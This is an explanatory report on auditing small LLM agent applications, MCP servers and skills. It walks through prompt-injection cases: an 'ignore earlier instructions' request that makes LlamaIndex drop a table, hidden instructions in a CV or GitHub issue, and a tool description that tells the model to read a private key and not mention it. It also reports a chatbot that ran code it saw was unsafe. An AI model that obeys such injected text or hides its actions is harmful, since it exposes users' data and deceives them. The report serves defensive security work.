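# Security review of the long tail of LLM agent applications

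## Agent applications, their long tail and what a security audit looks for

An agent application is software in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a database. Large companies publish some of these applications and employ people to secure them. The long tail consists of the many others that have a single author, few users and have never had a security review. An audit of the long tail looks for applications that could harm their users, whether the author made a mistake or intended the harm.

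### From a request to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. The application around it turns that text into actions by running a loop. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, by Shen, Dai and colleagues, describes the steps of this loop before analysing 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent applications. First, the user states a goal. The application puts the goal in a prompt with instructions the developer wrote beforehand and often some passages from stored documents. The model replies with a decision, such as looking up flights to Lisbon on 3 May. The application reads the reply, calls the flight-search tool and adds the result to the next prompt. The model then chooses the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is complete.

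An auditor cares most about where outside text enters the prompt and where the model's reply goes into a tool. Whoever wrote the outside text can influence the model's next choice, and the reply begins to have real effects when it reaches the tool.

### Applications, servers and skills

Small agent software comes in three common forms. A stand-alone application contains the whole agent loop, including its own prompts, model connection and tools.

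An MCP server contains only tools, which it offers to other people's agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting ten AI applications to twenty tools could take two hundred separate pieces of code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a single standard to replace them. The program that the user talks to, such as a chat application or coding assistant, is the host. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides a session into three stages. First the host fetches a list of the server's tools, with a plain-language description of each. Then the model picks a tool by comparing those descriptions with the user's request. Finally the model fills in the arguments, the host passes them on, and the server runs the matching code and returns the result. MCP sets the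 format of these messages but does not check that a tool's behavior matches its description.

Many people have built Model Context Protocol servers, and the first design principle in the protocol's *Architecture* (2026) helps explain why: servers "should be extremely easy to build", with the host handling the complex work.

A skill is even easier to write, because it doesn't have to contain any code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents, and compares it to an onboarding guide for a new employee. At startup the agent reads only each skill's name and description. When a request seems to match, it reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files if the task requires them. Anthropic's own skill for PDF documents keeps its advice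 on filling in forms in a separate file and includes a script that extracts the form fields. The agent can run that script without reading its code, in which case it sees only the output. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) distinguishes a tool, which performs one operation such as reading a file, from a skill, which describes a whole workflow that may call several tools.

### How a sentence deletes a table

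LlamaIndex is a software library that developers use to connect language models to their own data. One of its components, NLSQLRetriever, lets people question a database in ordinary English. Databases of this kind take commands in a language called SQL, so the component has a model do the translating. Shen and colleagues trace the code:

1. The component holds a prompt template with three blanks: the variety of SQL, a description of the tables, and the user's question. The user controls only the question.
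2. It fills in the blanks and sends the finished prompt to the model.
3. The model replies with an SQL statement, which the component extracts from the reply.
4. The component runs that statement on the database.

If someone asks for the total sales of each product, the model writes a SELECT statement, which only reads data. An attacker can instead tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions and drop the table city_stats. The model then writes DROP TABLE city_stats, and the component runs it, deleting the table. Nothing between steps 3 and 4 checks what type of statement the model has written.

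This flaw is CVE-2024-23751 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2024-23751*, from the US government's vulnerability database, lists five affected components in versions up to 0.9.34. OSV's *CVE-2024-23751* (2024), from an open vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

Four common auditing terms apply to this example. The user's question is *untrusted input*, meaning data that an attacker could have written. The call that runs the SQL is the *sink*, the dangerous operation at the end of the path. In other applications the sink may be a shell command (an instruction to the operating system), a file access or a web request. A *taint-style vulnerability* is a flaw that lets untrusted input reach a sink without adequate checks. The name comes from marking such input as tainted and tracking it through the program. *Prompt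 injection* is text that reaches a model as data but makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

The flaw is the missing check in front of the database, and prompt injection is one way to exploit it. NVD illustrates the flaw with the request "Drop the Students table", which contains no trick. The model translates the request into SQL, as the developers intended, and the database deletes the table.

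The two also differ in how fully they can be fixed. In ordinary SQL injection, an attacker slips a command into a form field. The well-known remedy is parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately, so the database never reads a value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompts allow no such separation. A model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Parameterised queries would not have protected LlamaIndex, because there the model writes the entire command. The remaining defence is to limit what the command can do. With a read-only database account, the DROP statement would fail, although an attacker could still read tables they should not see.

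The attacker also doesn't have to be the person typing. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. This is *indirect* prompt injection. It is probably the more likely route for an agent that runs on one person's own computer, since only the owner types to it.

The pattern in the LlamaIndex case is common. Of the 68 flaws that Shen and colleagues found in applications' tools, 52 arose because the application passed the model's output straight to a tool as an argument. However, their sample consists of well-known projects, so the mix may differ in the long tail.

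### Flaw, malice and intended power

An audit can turn up three quite different things, and programmes that put them all in one column labelled "vulnerable" run into trouble later.

A *careless flaw* is a mistake by an author who meant no harm. Sun and colleagues found one in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the file path, unchecked, into a shell command that runs with full administrator rights, so a crafted path could run any command. The right response is to tell the maintainer, who can repair the flaw. This is usually done through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline.

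*Deliberate malice* is harm that the author built in. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 campaign that put credential-stealing code into at least 1,184 skills in a single marketplace. Another campaign, in July, collected passwords and access keys from developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations before defenders disrupted it. Reporting such a skill privately to its author would only warn the attacker. The registry has to remove the skill, and everyone who installed it needs to know, because they must replace any credentials it could have read.

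*Intended power* is a dangerous capability that works as its author designed and described it. Some MCP servers exist to run shell commands, so Sun and colleagues leave them out of their count of vulnerabilities. Since there is no flaw to patch, the sensible responses are to limit where the tool runs and what it can reach, to ask for confirmation before it acts, and to describe clearly what the user is installing.

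Some real cases are harder to classify. LlamaIndex's maintainers replied to the report that text-to-SQL will always be open to exploits and that developers must use it safely, which in effect classifies the problem as intended power. Shen and colleagues found a similar difficulty in MetaGPT, an agent that writes software and runs it as a test. If a user asks for a disk-cleaning program, a proper test has to delete files. They conclude that there is no generally accepted boundary between function and vulnerability for tools this open-ended.

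An auditor can still apply a rough test by checking whether the effect goes beyond the described behavior. Running arbitrary commands goes well beyond writing a file, so the bytebot case is a flaw. Deleting a table goes beyond retrieving an answer, so the LlamaIndex case is also a flaw by this test, whatever its maintainers think. But the test assumes an honest description, which a malicious author won't provide. Reading the code often doesn't settle the question either, because a skill that copies a folder to a remote server could be a backup tool, a backup tool with a badly chosen default, or malware that steals files.

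For the same reason, a count of "vulnerable" items is not an estimate of how many authors are criminals. Li and colleagues cite a January 2026 scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% contained at least one vulnerability, in categories that include prompt injection and data exfiltration (sending data out without permission).

### Scans, tests and error rates

A *static scan* examines code or text without running it, while a *dynamic test* runs the application and observes what it does. Static scanning takes little enough effort to use on every application, but it can only identify suspected flaws. A *confirmed finding* is a reported flaw whose harmful effect someone has observed in a running copy of the application.

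A scanner's *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of bad items it flags. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged items that are bad. People often mistake a low false positive rate for high precision. Suppose 20 skills in a catalogue of 1,000 are bad, and a scanner flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is only 5%, but its precision is about 27%, so nearly three out of four flagged skills are harmless.

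### What puts an application in the long tail

Three things place an application in the long tail: few users to notice faults, few maintainers (often just one), and little outside scrutiny. They usually go together, but an application can become neglected while people still depend on it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out that many popular MCP servers are no longer actively maintained. It also describes how a developer can put up a trivial weather server with no restrictions, which someone later adapts to handle sensitive data about the people or equipment at each location.

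The damage a small application can do depends on its access, and it can often access everything its user can. The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Security Best Practices* warns that a server on the user's own machine runs with the same privileges as the program that connects to it, and that a bug in a legitimate server can destroy as much data as an attacker can. According to the NSA, people who connect the MCP server for GitHub give it blanket access to act for them, which can cover private code projects as well as public ones. Li and colleagues explain that approving a skill once, at installation, covers every later session, even if the author later changes the skill. Some hosts confine skills to a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, but others let their scripts do whatever the user could do. Even a skill with only a dozen users may therefore have access to all of their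 passwords, private files and cloud accounts.

### Who does the auditing

Registry operators run the public catalogues from which users and agents install servers, skills and packages. They can inspect what authors submit, including updates, and they can refuse an entry, label it or take it down. They have no control over users' machines, so copies of a removed skill remain wherever someone installed it. Li and colleagues add that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so the same author can return under a new name.

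Outside researchers can compare applications across many registries and run any whose code is public, as Sun and colleagues did after scanning 39,884 repositories of MCP servers. They cannot repair or remove applications themselves, so they depend on maintainers and registries to act on their reports.

The companies that make the hosts are in a stronger position. Under MCP's design, the host keeps the full conversation, handles the traffic with every server, and enforces consent and security policy, while each server receives only the information it needs. A platform company can therefore add a confirmation step, or a sandbox for local servers, that protects users even from applications nobody has examined. However, it cannot see the code of a server that runs on someone else's computer. Not all hosts enforce the same rules, either. A skill's author can list the tools the skill may use. Anthropic's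 Claude Code applies that list, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it.

Employers see only a small share of all agent applications, but they can find out which ones their own staff run, and with which accounts and data. The NSA advises them to prefer maintained projects, give MCP servers their strictest code audit, and keep an internal registry of servers for their staff. An employer can also ban an application or cut back its credentials the same day, without waiting for the maintainer to reply.

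If none of these has reviewed a skill, the user has to review it. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources, and reading the bundled files before using one from anywhere else. Even careful reading has limits because, as Li and colleagues point out, a skill's files do not show everything an agent will do with them across all the requests it might receive.

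## Why small agent applications escape security review

### The hours a review would take

The most obvious reason is the number of applications. Sun and colleagues collected 39,884 repositories of MCP servers. If a reviewer spent four hours on each, reading the code, tracing every tool to its sinks and writing up the result, reviewing every server once would take about 160,000 hours, or 80 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. The total would be 20 person-years at one hour each, or about 320 at two working days each.

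Updates add to the review work. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a census of the official MCP registry in August 2026, eleven months after its earliest entry, and compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions. At half an hour per pair, reviewing them would take roughly nine more person-years. Many of the changes matter. In the servers that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed, developers had changed or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

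Software can do much of the reading, but some of the work is still manual. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, ran SonarQube, a general-purpose code scanner, on 583 MCP servers in four days on one laptop. They also wanted to use mcp-scan, which looks for weaknesses specific to MCP, but they first had to install each server and supply its dependencies, access tokens and other credentials. They found this so laborious that they scanned a random sample of 83 instead. Machine time is less of an obstacle, since Sun and colleagues' pipeline averages about 15 minutes per server if the server starts.

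Somebody must also check what a scanner reports. Kraishan's scanner produced 4,719 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take one person a little over a year, so a small team could realistically do it. But a scanner reports only what its rules describe, and agent applications vary enough that many of those rules miss problems in them.

### Variety

Programming language is a fairly minor obstacle to review. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that 55.0% of 8,060 servers were written in JavaScript and 38.3% in Python. Sun and colleagues' scanner handles both, but it cannot analyze the remaining 540 or so, most of them in Go, until someone writes new queries and sink lists for those languages. Checklists also work less well for these languages. A reviewer can check a Python or TypeScript server for pydantic or zod,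 popular libraries that reject input of the wrong shape, but Go and Rust servers tend to rely on hand-written checks that the reviewer has to find.

Agent frameworks cause a bigger problem because they contain parts that ordinary code scanners do not recognize. According to *Agent Audit* (2026), none of three widely used scanners, Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, models where a tool begins, what an MCP configuration file means, or the fact that a model's output is untrusted. A scanner that treats the model's output as safe would miss the LlamaIndex flaw, in which that output was the SQL command itself.

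*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that established scanners found only 14–25% of the flaws in a benchmark built from agent software. Their rules cover web and library code, but not the code that builds prompts, loads skills, writes to an agent's memory or asks for permission. The study showed that this can be fixed by adding a layer of agent-specific rules without altering the scanners, but someone still has to write such rules for each new kind of framework.

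Another difficulty is finding where a tool starts. To trace a tool, a reviewer needs the function that runs when an agent calls it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, found three common ways for a developer to connect the two:

- A marker above a function, called a decorator, turns that function into a tool.
- A registration call names the tool and points to its function.
- A dispatcher receives every request and branches on the tool's name.

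In arxiv-mcp-server, which searches academic papers, the agent calls the tool *search_papers*, and a dispatcher named *call_tool* passes the request to *handle_search*. A scanner that looks for a function named *search_papers* therefore finds nothing. Ye and colleagues' system searches for three patterns and, if none fits, has a language model identify the function from the surrounding code.

Finding the function doesn't always show what a tool can do, because tools often share code. One file-handling server in Ye and colleagues' study has 14 tools in a single codebase. In another server, a shared search function can filter papers by year, but the tool that calls it never supplies a year, so the filtering code never runs for that tool. A scanner that doesn't check which shared code each tool can run will report flaws that no agent can trigger.

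Even recognising an MCP server takes some work. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service, had to score GitHub projects on several clues, including their dependencies, import statements and configuration files, because no single marker identifies a server. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) started from 3,058 candidate repositories that looked active, but 660 of them contained no working MCP code. It can also be hard to tell which servers a stand-alone application uses. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that there is no single enforced way for an application to declare them. The chat application NextChat reads them from mcp_config.json, but another application may keep them elsewhere. A reviewer may therefore have to read most of the program to list every tool it can reach.

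The questions a reviewer should ask also depend on the transport, which is how messages travel between host and server. A local server usually exchanges text with a host on the same machine, so the reviewer mainly needs to know which files and commands it can reach. For a remote server, the reviewer also needs to know who can connect and where the user's credentials go. A checklist that covered only local servers would miss the most common serious weakness in Kraishan's census, exposure to a network without proper authentication. The scanner flagged this weakness in 9.57% of servers, or about 6.8% after Kraishan corrected for false alarms. It flagged a serious weakness of some kind in 44.2% of servers using SSE, an older, deprecated transport, compared with 12.3% of those using its successor, streamable HTTP. Kraishan could obtain source code for only two thirds of the registry, and a source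 scanner cannot check the rest.

Finally, the user chooses the model and the host, and both affect what a flaw can do. Sun and colleagues varied the model operating the tools on 130 servers with known flaws. In one set of runs, with the same model writing the attacks throughout, they triggered flaws in 70 to 80 servers, depending on which model operated the tools, though some of that difference may be chance. A greater worry for testers is that the model may change the arguments it passes to a tool. In a server called context-sync, a file path could break out of its quotation marks and run a command. The model operating the tool kept rewriting the malicious path into a harmless one, and passed it on intact only after several rounds of rewording. A tester who stopped after three rounds would have recorded the tool as safe.

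Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, although Claude Code now also offers isolation modes. A reviewer therefore can't give a skill one severity rating that holds on every host. The reviewer also can't easily tell how tight a sandbox should be, because skill authors don't have to state what access their skills need.

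### What the maintenance figures show

Measurements are mixed on whether the long tail is abandoned software, as people often describe it. This is partly because each study excluded different projects before counting.

| Study | Data from | Left out first | Remaining | Activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasan and colleagues | March 2025 | Projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars | 583 of 1,899 servers | Median 5.5 commits a week |
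| Guo and colleagues | July–September 2025 | Placeholders, unchanged copies, idle projects | 8,060 of 16,950 servers | 40.9% updated within 90 days |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Servers whose code was unavailable | 14,353 of 21,643 servers | Median repository updated 16 days earlier |

Hasan and colleagues took 343 servers from Anthropic's public list and found another 1,556 by searching GitHub for code that imports the official MCP libraries. The 583 that passed their filter had a median of 5.5 commits (saved code changes) a week, more than double the 2.5 reported for ordinary open-source projects. This rate probably reflects the burst of activity at the start of a project, since the median server had only about 36 commits in total, less than seven weeks' work at that pace, and MCP itself was only four months old. The median server also had two contributors and had received only two issues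 (bug reports or requests) in its lifetime, so developers were getting very little feedback from users.

The star filter matters more than the commit rate. GitHub users star projects to bookmark the ones they like, and Hasan and colleagues' threshold of ten stars removed 69% of their servers, so their health figures describe the better-known minority. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) filtered more strictly. It excluded personal projects with fewer than five contributors and anything with fewer than 100 commits, among other rules, and kept 473 of 1,774 repositories. Such filters make sense for studying how developers work, but they remove most of the long tail. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an earlier collection of about 14,000 MCP servers and clients, most of which had fewer than ten stars.

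Guo and colleagues looked further down the long tail. They crawled six marketplaces and found 8,401 valid projects, of which 8,060 were servers and 341 were clients, the programs that connect to servers. More than half of the raw entries failed their filter, which was correct for 93.5% of the 500 entries they checked by hand. They report that 40.9% of the valid servers were last updated within 90 days, 37.2% between 90 days and a year ago, and 21.9% more than a year ago.

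The last figure can't be right as stated. MCP was less than a year old at the time, and adding MCP support to an older project would have counted as an update. The study's filter was also supposed to exclude anything idle for twelve months. It is safer to say that more than half of the servers had gone three months without an update, though that figure comes from the same tally and may also be unreliable.

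Kraishan's census is the most recent and applied no popularity filter. Almost half of the servers with available code had no stars, and the median server had one. Yet the median repository had been updated only 16 days before the census, which suggests that the author of a typical entry was still working on it. There were also signs of abandonment. Of the 17,190 servers that listed a GitHub repository, 2,548 pointed to one that no longer existed. Servers on the internet are even less stable. In MCPEvol-Bench, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks, and in *Exposed by Design* (2026), 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between two measurements about three days apart.

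Those recent updates do little for security. Kraishan found no reliable difference between servers updated within the past 180 days and staler ones in how often the scanner flagged a serious weakness. The amount of code mattered far more. The odds of a serious flag nearly doubled each time the number of files grew by a factor of about 2.7, partly because a pattern scanner has more chances to find a match in a larger program. *Stars Don't Save You*, by the security vendor TrendAI, analysed 9,695 servers and also found that neither activity nor verification badges reliably indicated security.

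Small agent applications are neglected mainly in that few people read their code. An author can commit code every day without anyone else looking at it, so a recent update is weak evidence that a project has been reviewed. It is even weaker evidence that the project isn't malicious, because an attacker has good reason to keep it looking active.

### What has changed since npm

npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, grew up with many of the same problems. Anyone could publish without a review, and a package could run its author's code with the privileges of whoever installed it. Kraishan notes that package registries took about a decade to develop protections such as signatures, records of where a package came from and automated malware checks. The MCP ecosystem still largely lacks them.

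npm did have one feature that helped reviewers. Its packages depend heavily on one another, and earlier research that Kraishan cites found that risk was concentrated in a small set of maintainers. Checking those maintainers' packages protects a great many programs at once. An MCP server usually sits at the other end of the chain, where a user installs it directly and little else depends on it. Checking a popular server therefore probably protects only its own users. Reviewing the libraries underneath would reach further, since many servers share the same few, but it wouldn't catch mistakes in the servers' own code.

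Agent software can also contain dangerous instructions written in prose. Ye and colleagues describe a tool whose code simply uploads a file together with a note. The tool's description, however, instructs the model to read the user's private key first, pass its contents along as the note, and not mention doing so. A scanner that skips descriptions as documentation will find only an ordinary upload function. A skill may consist entirely of prose instructions.

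The second change is that agents have more authority. An npm package could already misuse a developer's machine, but an agent can also act through the user's email, calendar and cloud accounts, and indirect prompt injection may let an attacker direct it. Some servers make such actions harder to trace. Kraishan's scanner flagged 98 servers as taking a credential from the caller and forwarding it to another service, whose logs then attribute the server's actions to the user. A manual check of a sample of such flags confirmed about four in five.

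Publishing has become easier as well. Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024. A plugin's author had to describe every operation in a formal specification, and the plugin could do nothing outside it. The code ran on the author's own servers, and OpenAI put every plugin through automated and human checks before listing it. Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake among developers and users to the programming skill plugins required and the narrow range of things they could do. MCP, which came later, had no mandatory review, and writing a skill doesn't require programming. A skill can now consist of one text file, and several dozen agent products accept the format. Marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major marketplaces require no security review.

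### Small programs are easier to read

The long tail's size can be misleading, because the programs in it are small. The median server in Hasan and colleagues' study had about 925 lines of code in nine files, compared with a figure of 21,168 lines for general open-source software. Much of the code is also routine. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 official servers and found that 88.6% relied at least partly on a company's existing web service. Of those, 92% were bare wrappers, which pass requests on and add no logic of their own.

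That finding still took careful manual work. Two people independently traced each tool from its registration to its first outside request to establish whether it called the company's web service, and a third helped settle disagreements. The question was fairly simple, and the 116 servers all came from an official list and had at least ten stars, whereas a security reviewer has to answer harder questions about less tidy code.

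Small programs can also contain serious flaws. For example, Sun and colleagues confirmed a command-injection flaw in aider-mcp-server, which has about 1,400 lines of code.

The objection justifies a lower estimate of the hours per server. If one hour is enough for a bare wrapper, the first pass drops from 80 person-years towards 20. That is still far more than a volunteer group could manage, and reviewing updates would add to it.

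### Well-funded agents fail too

Another objection is that neglect can't be the real problem, because professionally developed agents have the same flaws. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a system, that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Both targets were proprietary products, developed under stricter coding standards and review than most open-source projects.

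The first product read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. An outsider with permission only to file reports could hide instructions in one, using formatting that GitHub does not display. A developer would see a seemingly harmless report and tag it for the assistant, which then read the raw text, including the hidden instructions. The development team had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands have lesser-known options that run other commands. The testers used these options to take control of the container, the supposedly isolated environment where the assistant ran. From there they could reach stored copies of other customers' code.

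The team had treated tagging a report as consent to everything the assistant then did, but the developer who tagged it couldn't see the hidden text. The team had also relied on the monitoring that already protected its other cloud software. That monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious actions came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let customers build their own chatbots and give them tools. When asked to write code that would open a connection for an attacker, the model recognised the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging page also let customers run their own code without going through the model. The container held sensitive certificates and placed no limits on outgoing connections. Files from one session could remain in a later one, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

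These cases show that money and formal review are not enough. But two cases, with no comparable test of small applications, can't show that commercial agents are as unsafe as the long tail. IBM's researchers had access to the code and a separate copy of the first product to attack. They reported their findings to people responsible for the products, and both development teams explained what protections they had put in place. By contrast, the author of a server with one star is unlikely to get a penetration test, and may lack the time or knowledge to act on a report, or disagree that it describes a flaw.

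The tests suggest that part of the difficulty is a lack of expertise, even among the professional teams. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that securing agents now takes more knowledge than a typical developer can be expected to have. They want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call. A developer working alone could use these protections without knowing about prompt injection.

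## Listing the applications and choosing which to examine first

A team that can't review every agent application has to find out which ones exist and then decide which to review first. No catalogue is complete, and many entries change or disappear while the team is working through them.

### Combining sources

Public catalogues overlap little. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three directories of MCP servers, MCP.so, Pulse and Glama, and found 3,494 servers that appeared only in MCP.so and 862 that appeared in all three. A team that used only Pulse or Glama would therefore miss thousands. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) combined several registries to collect 67,057 entries. Package registries are harder to search. npm has no category for MCP servers, and a keyword search also returns packages that aren't servers.

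Skills have no central registry, and developers mostly share them by copying folders from one project to another. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) found 3,797,117 skill files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Every skill contains a file called SKILL.md, so the study could search by name, but GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search. The study therefore searched one range of file sizes at a time and split any range that exceeded the limit until every search fitted. GitHub estimated about 349,000 matches, less than a tenth of what the study retrieved, so its estimate is a poor guide to whether a crawl has finished.

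Even 3.8 million is a lower bound. GitHub's search leaves out dormant repositories, files over 384 KB and most forks (copies of a repository under another account), and nobody outside a company can search its private code. Adding other sources doesn't make up for an incomplete search of GitHub, the largest one. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) added copies of known skill repositories and the index of a skill registry, but ended up with only 138,133 distinct skills, perhaps partly because its crawl was earlier.

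### One record per application

The next step is to remove duplicates, usually with a content hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and in practice different files don't. Grouping by hash reduced Destefanis and colleagues' collection to 1,877,981 distinct texts, because 50.5% of the files were exact copies of another. Reading each text only once therefore halves the work. The record should still list the location of every copy, since a flaw in the text affects them all and their owners need to be told.

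Hashing SKILL.md alone is risky because an attacker could copy a trusted skill's instructions and change only the script. A hash of the whole folder would reveal the difference. Hashes don't help reviewers find slightly altered copies, though, because changing one character produces a new hash. *Technical Report: Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) notes that attackers republish the same malicious skill under new identifiers and author names, so the record should also name the publisher and keep the text itself to let reviewers look for near-copies.

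The check for duplicates has to cover all sources together. *SkillsBench* (2026) removed duplicates within each source and then added the totals to get 2,014,000 skills. Marketplaces often index files that are already on GitHub, so this total probably counts some skills twice.

Each entry also needs an identifier that stays the same when its name changes. In *After the Party*, a study of ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tracked each listing by the registry's internal identifier and used its readable name only to find the page. Names can cause retrieval to fail. The crawler in *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) retrieved only 1,520 of 5,128 ClawHub entries. Its log recorded 286 failures, but 269 of those entries turned out to be retrievable. Most of the 269 had failed because a file path no longer existed or the crawler had split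 a hyphenated author name in the wrong place.

An application can keep its name while the software behind it changes. Kraishan found 370 servers in the official MCP registry that had kept their names but moved their remote address to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry does not distinguish a move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

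Finally, the team should save each crawl as a separate, dated copy and never overwrite it. Xiong and Zhang crawled ClawHub in March 2026, then reused the same storage in June and overwrote most of the March records. They had to reconstruct the March list from creation dates and an archive of the skill files. Registry dates can also be misleading. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) first measured how long entries lasted from the registry's publication date. The result looked plausible but was wrong, because the registry resets that date with every new version.

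A workable record contains at least:

- the registry's internal identifier, the current name and the publisher
- every location where a copy appears
- the version and a hash of the complete folder or package
- for a remote server, its host and the list of tools it returned
- the dates when the team first and last saw it

Counts should also be dated, because a registry can grow quickly. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, crawled the whole official registry twice and found 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day. Growth at that rate could alone explain the gap between Afsar's August figure and Kraishan's. The largest marketplace figure comes from *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), which could download only 87.4% of the skills listed on the marketplace SkillsMP.

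| Population | Date | Count | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servers in the official MCP registry | August 2026 | 21,643 | Kraishan |
| Servers in the official MCP registry | 22 August 2026 | 24,135 | Afsar |
| Confirmed MCP servers on the internet | July 2026 | 640 | *Exposed by Design* |
| Skills listed on ClawHub | 22 June 2026 | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| Skills listed on SkillsMP | 6 June 2026 | 1,640,440 | *Skills Are Not Islands* |
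| Distinct skill files on public GitHub | July 2026 | 1,877,981 | Destefanis and colleagues |

Adding these rows together would be a mistake, because they overlap and count different things.

### Servers that disappear

Remote servers are especially hard to list because anyone can put one on the internet without registering it. *Exposed by Design* collected candidate addresses from eleven sources in July 2026. Some were directories, package registries and code hosts. Others were public logs of web certificates, which reveal host names containing "mcp", and search engines such as Shodan that index machines connected to the internet. The study merged addresses that differed only in details such as a trailing slash, then sent each one the opening message of an MCP session. It counted an address as a server only if the reply gave a protocol version and a set of capabilities.

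Most candidates failed this check. The largest run, on 24 July, began with 4,110 addresses and confirmed 296 servers. The four runs together confirmed 640 different servers. Servers that required a login before replying generally failed the check, so the confirmed list probably over-represents open servers.

The list is also far from complete. In May 2026, the search engine Censys showed about 21,000 MCP addresses. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covered 7,973 servers using only two search engines. Different search terms and confirmation rules probably explain much of the gap.

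Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded three days later. Some may only have been in sleep mode or briefly offline. The number of confirmed servers had jumped from 140 to 464 in the three days before 21 July, and new servers alone are unlikely to explain that increase.

Short-lived servers probably come and go quickly while others last, so the same share is unlikely to vanish every three days. At that rate, fewer than one server in 200 would be left after a month, but in *MCPEvol-Bench*, which followed a different set of hosted servers, just over half still worked in week twelve. Bharti found a similar pattern in the official registry's entries. Projecting the daily rate of change forward predicted that 35.8% of entries would change within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the same entries kept changing.

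A list of addresses can be badly out of date within days. A team should contact each server again just before reviewing it, and try more than once before recording it as gone. It should save the tool list the server returns, because it may not be able to retrieve the list again. Linking each finding to the source code or publisher, where possible, also helps, since the same flawed code can reappear at a new address. If a server stops responding, its entry should stay in the inventory with the date of the last contact.

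Servers that users install on their own machines have a similar problem. Afsar drew 400 of them at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 48.8% started properly, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed for other reasons. In the same test, 66.7% of 24 well-known, hand-picked servers started properly. A team that plans to test 200 local servers should expect to draw about 400. It should also report the failures, because replacing them with working servers without saying so would overstate how much of the registry works.

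### Agents inside companies

An employer also needs to list the agents its staff run, some of which won't be in any public catalogue. Software that employees use without the IT department's approval is called shadow IT, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why the usual ways of finding it often miss agents. An agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, which has no installer and so doesn't appear in an inventory of installed software. Network logs may record an encrypted connection to a model provider, but not which program opened it, and they record nothing if the model runs on the laptop itself.

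Asking employees won't reveal everything either. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. The survey covered AI tools in general, so it is weak evidence of how many people run agents.

Vendors publish more specific figures, but these deserve caution. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight*, Reco found that 80% of AI tools have no IT oversight. Reco sells AI security products and took the data from its own platform, whose customers may not be typical. An "AI tool" is also not necessarily an agent.

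Suspicious behavior alone isn't enough to identify an agent. An agent connects to a remote service and runs commands, but so does an ordinary program installing packages from npm. Canale and Soulis tested detection rules on "behavioural twins", programs that act just like an agent but connect to a service with no AI in it. Two rules based only on behavior wrongly flagged every twin.

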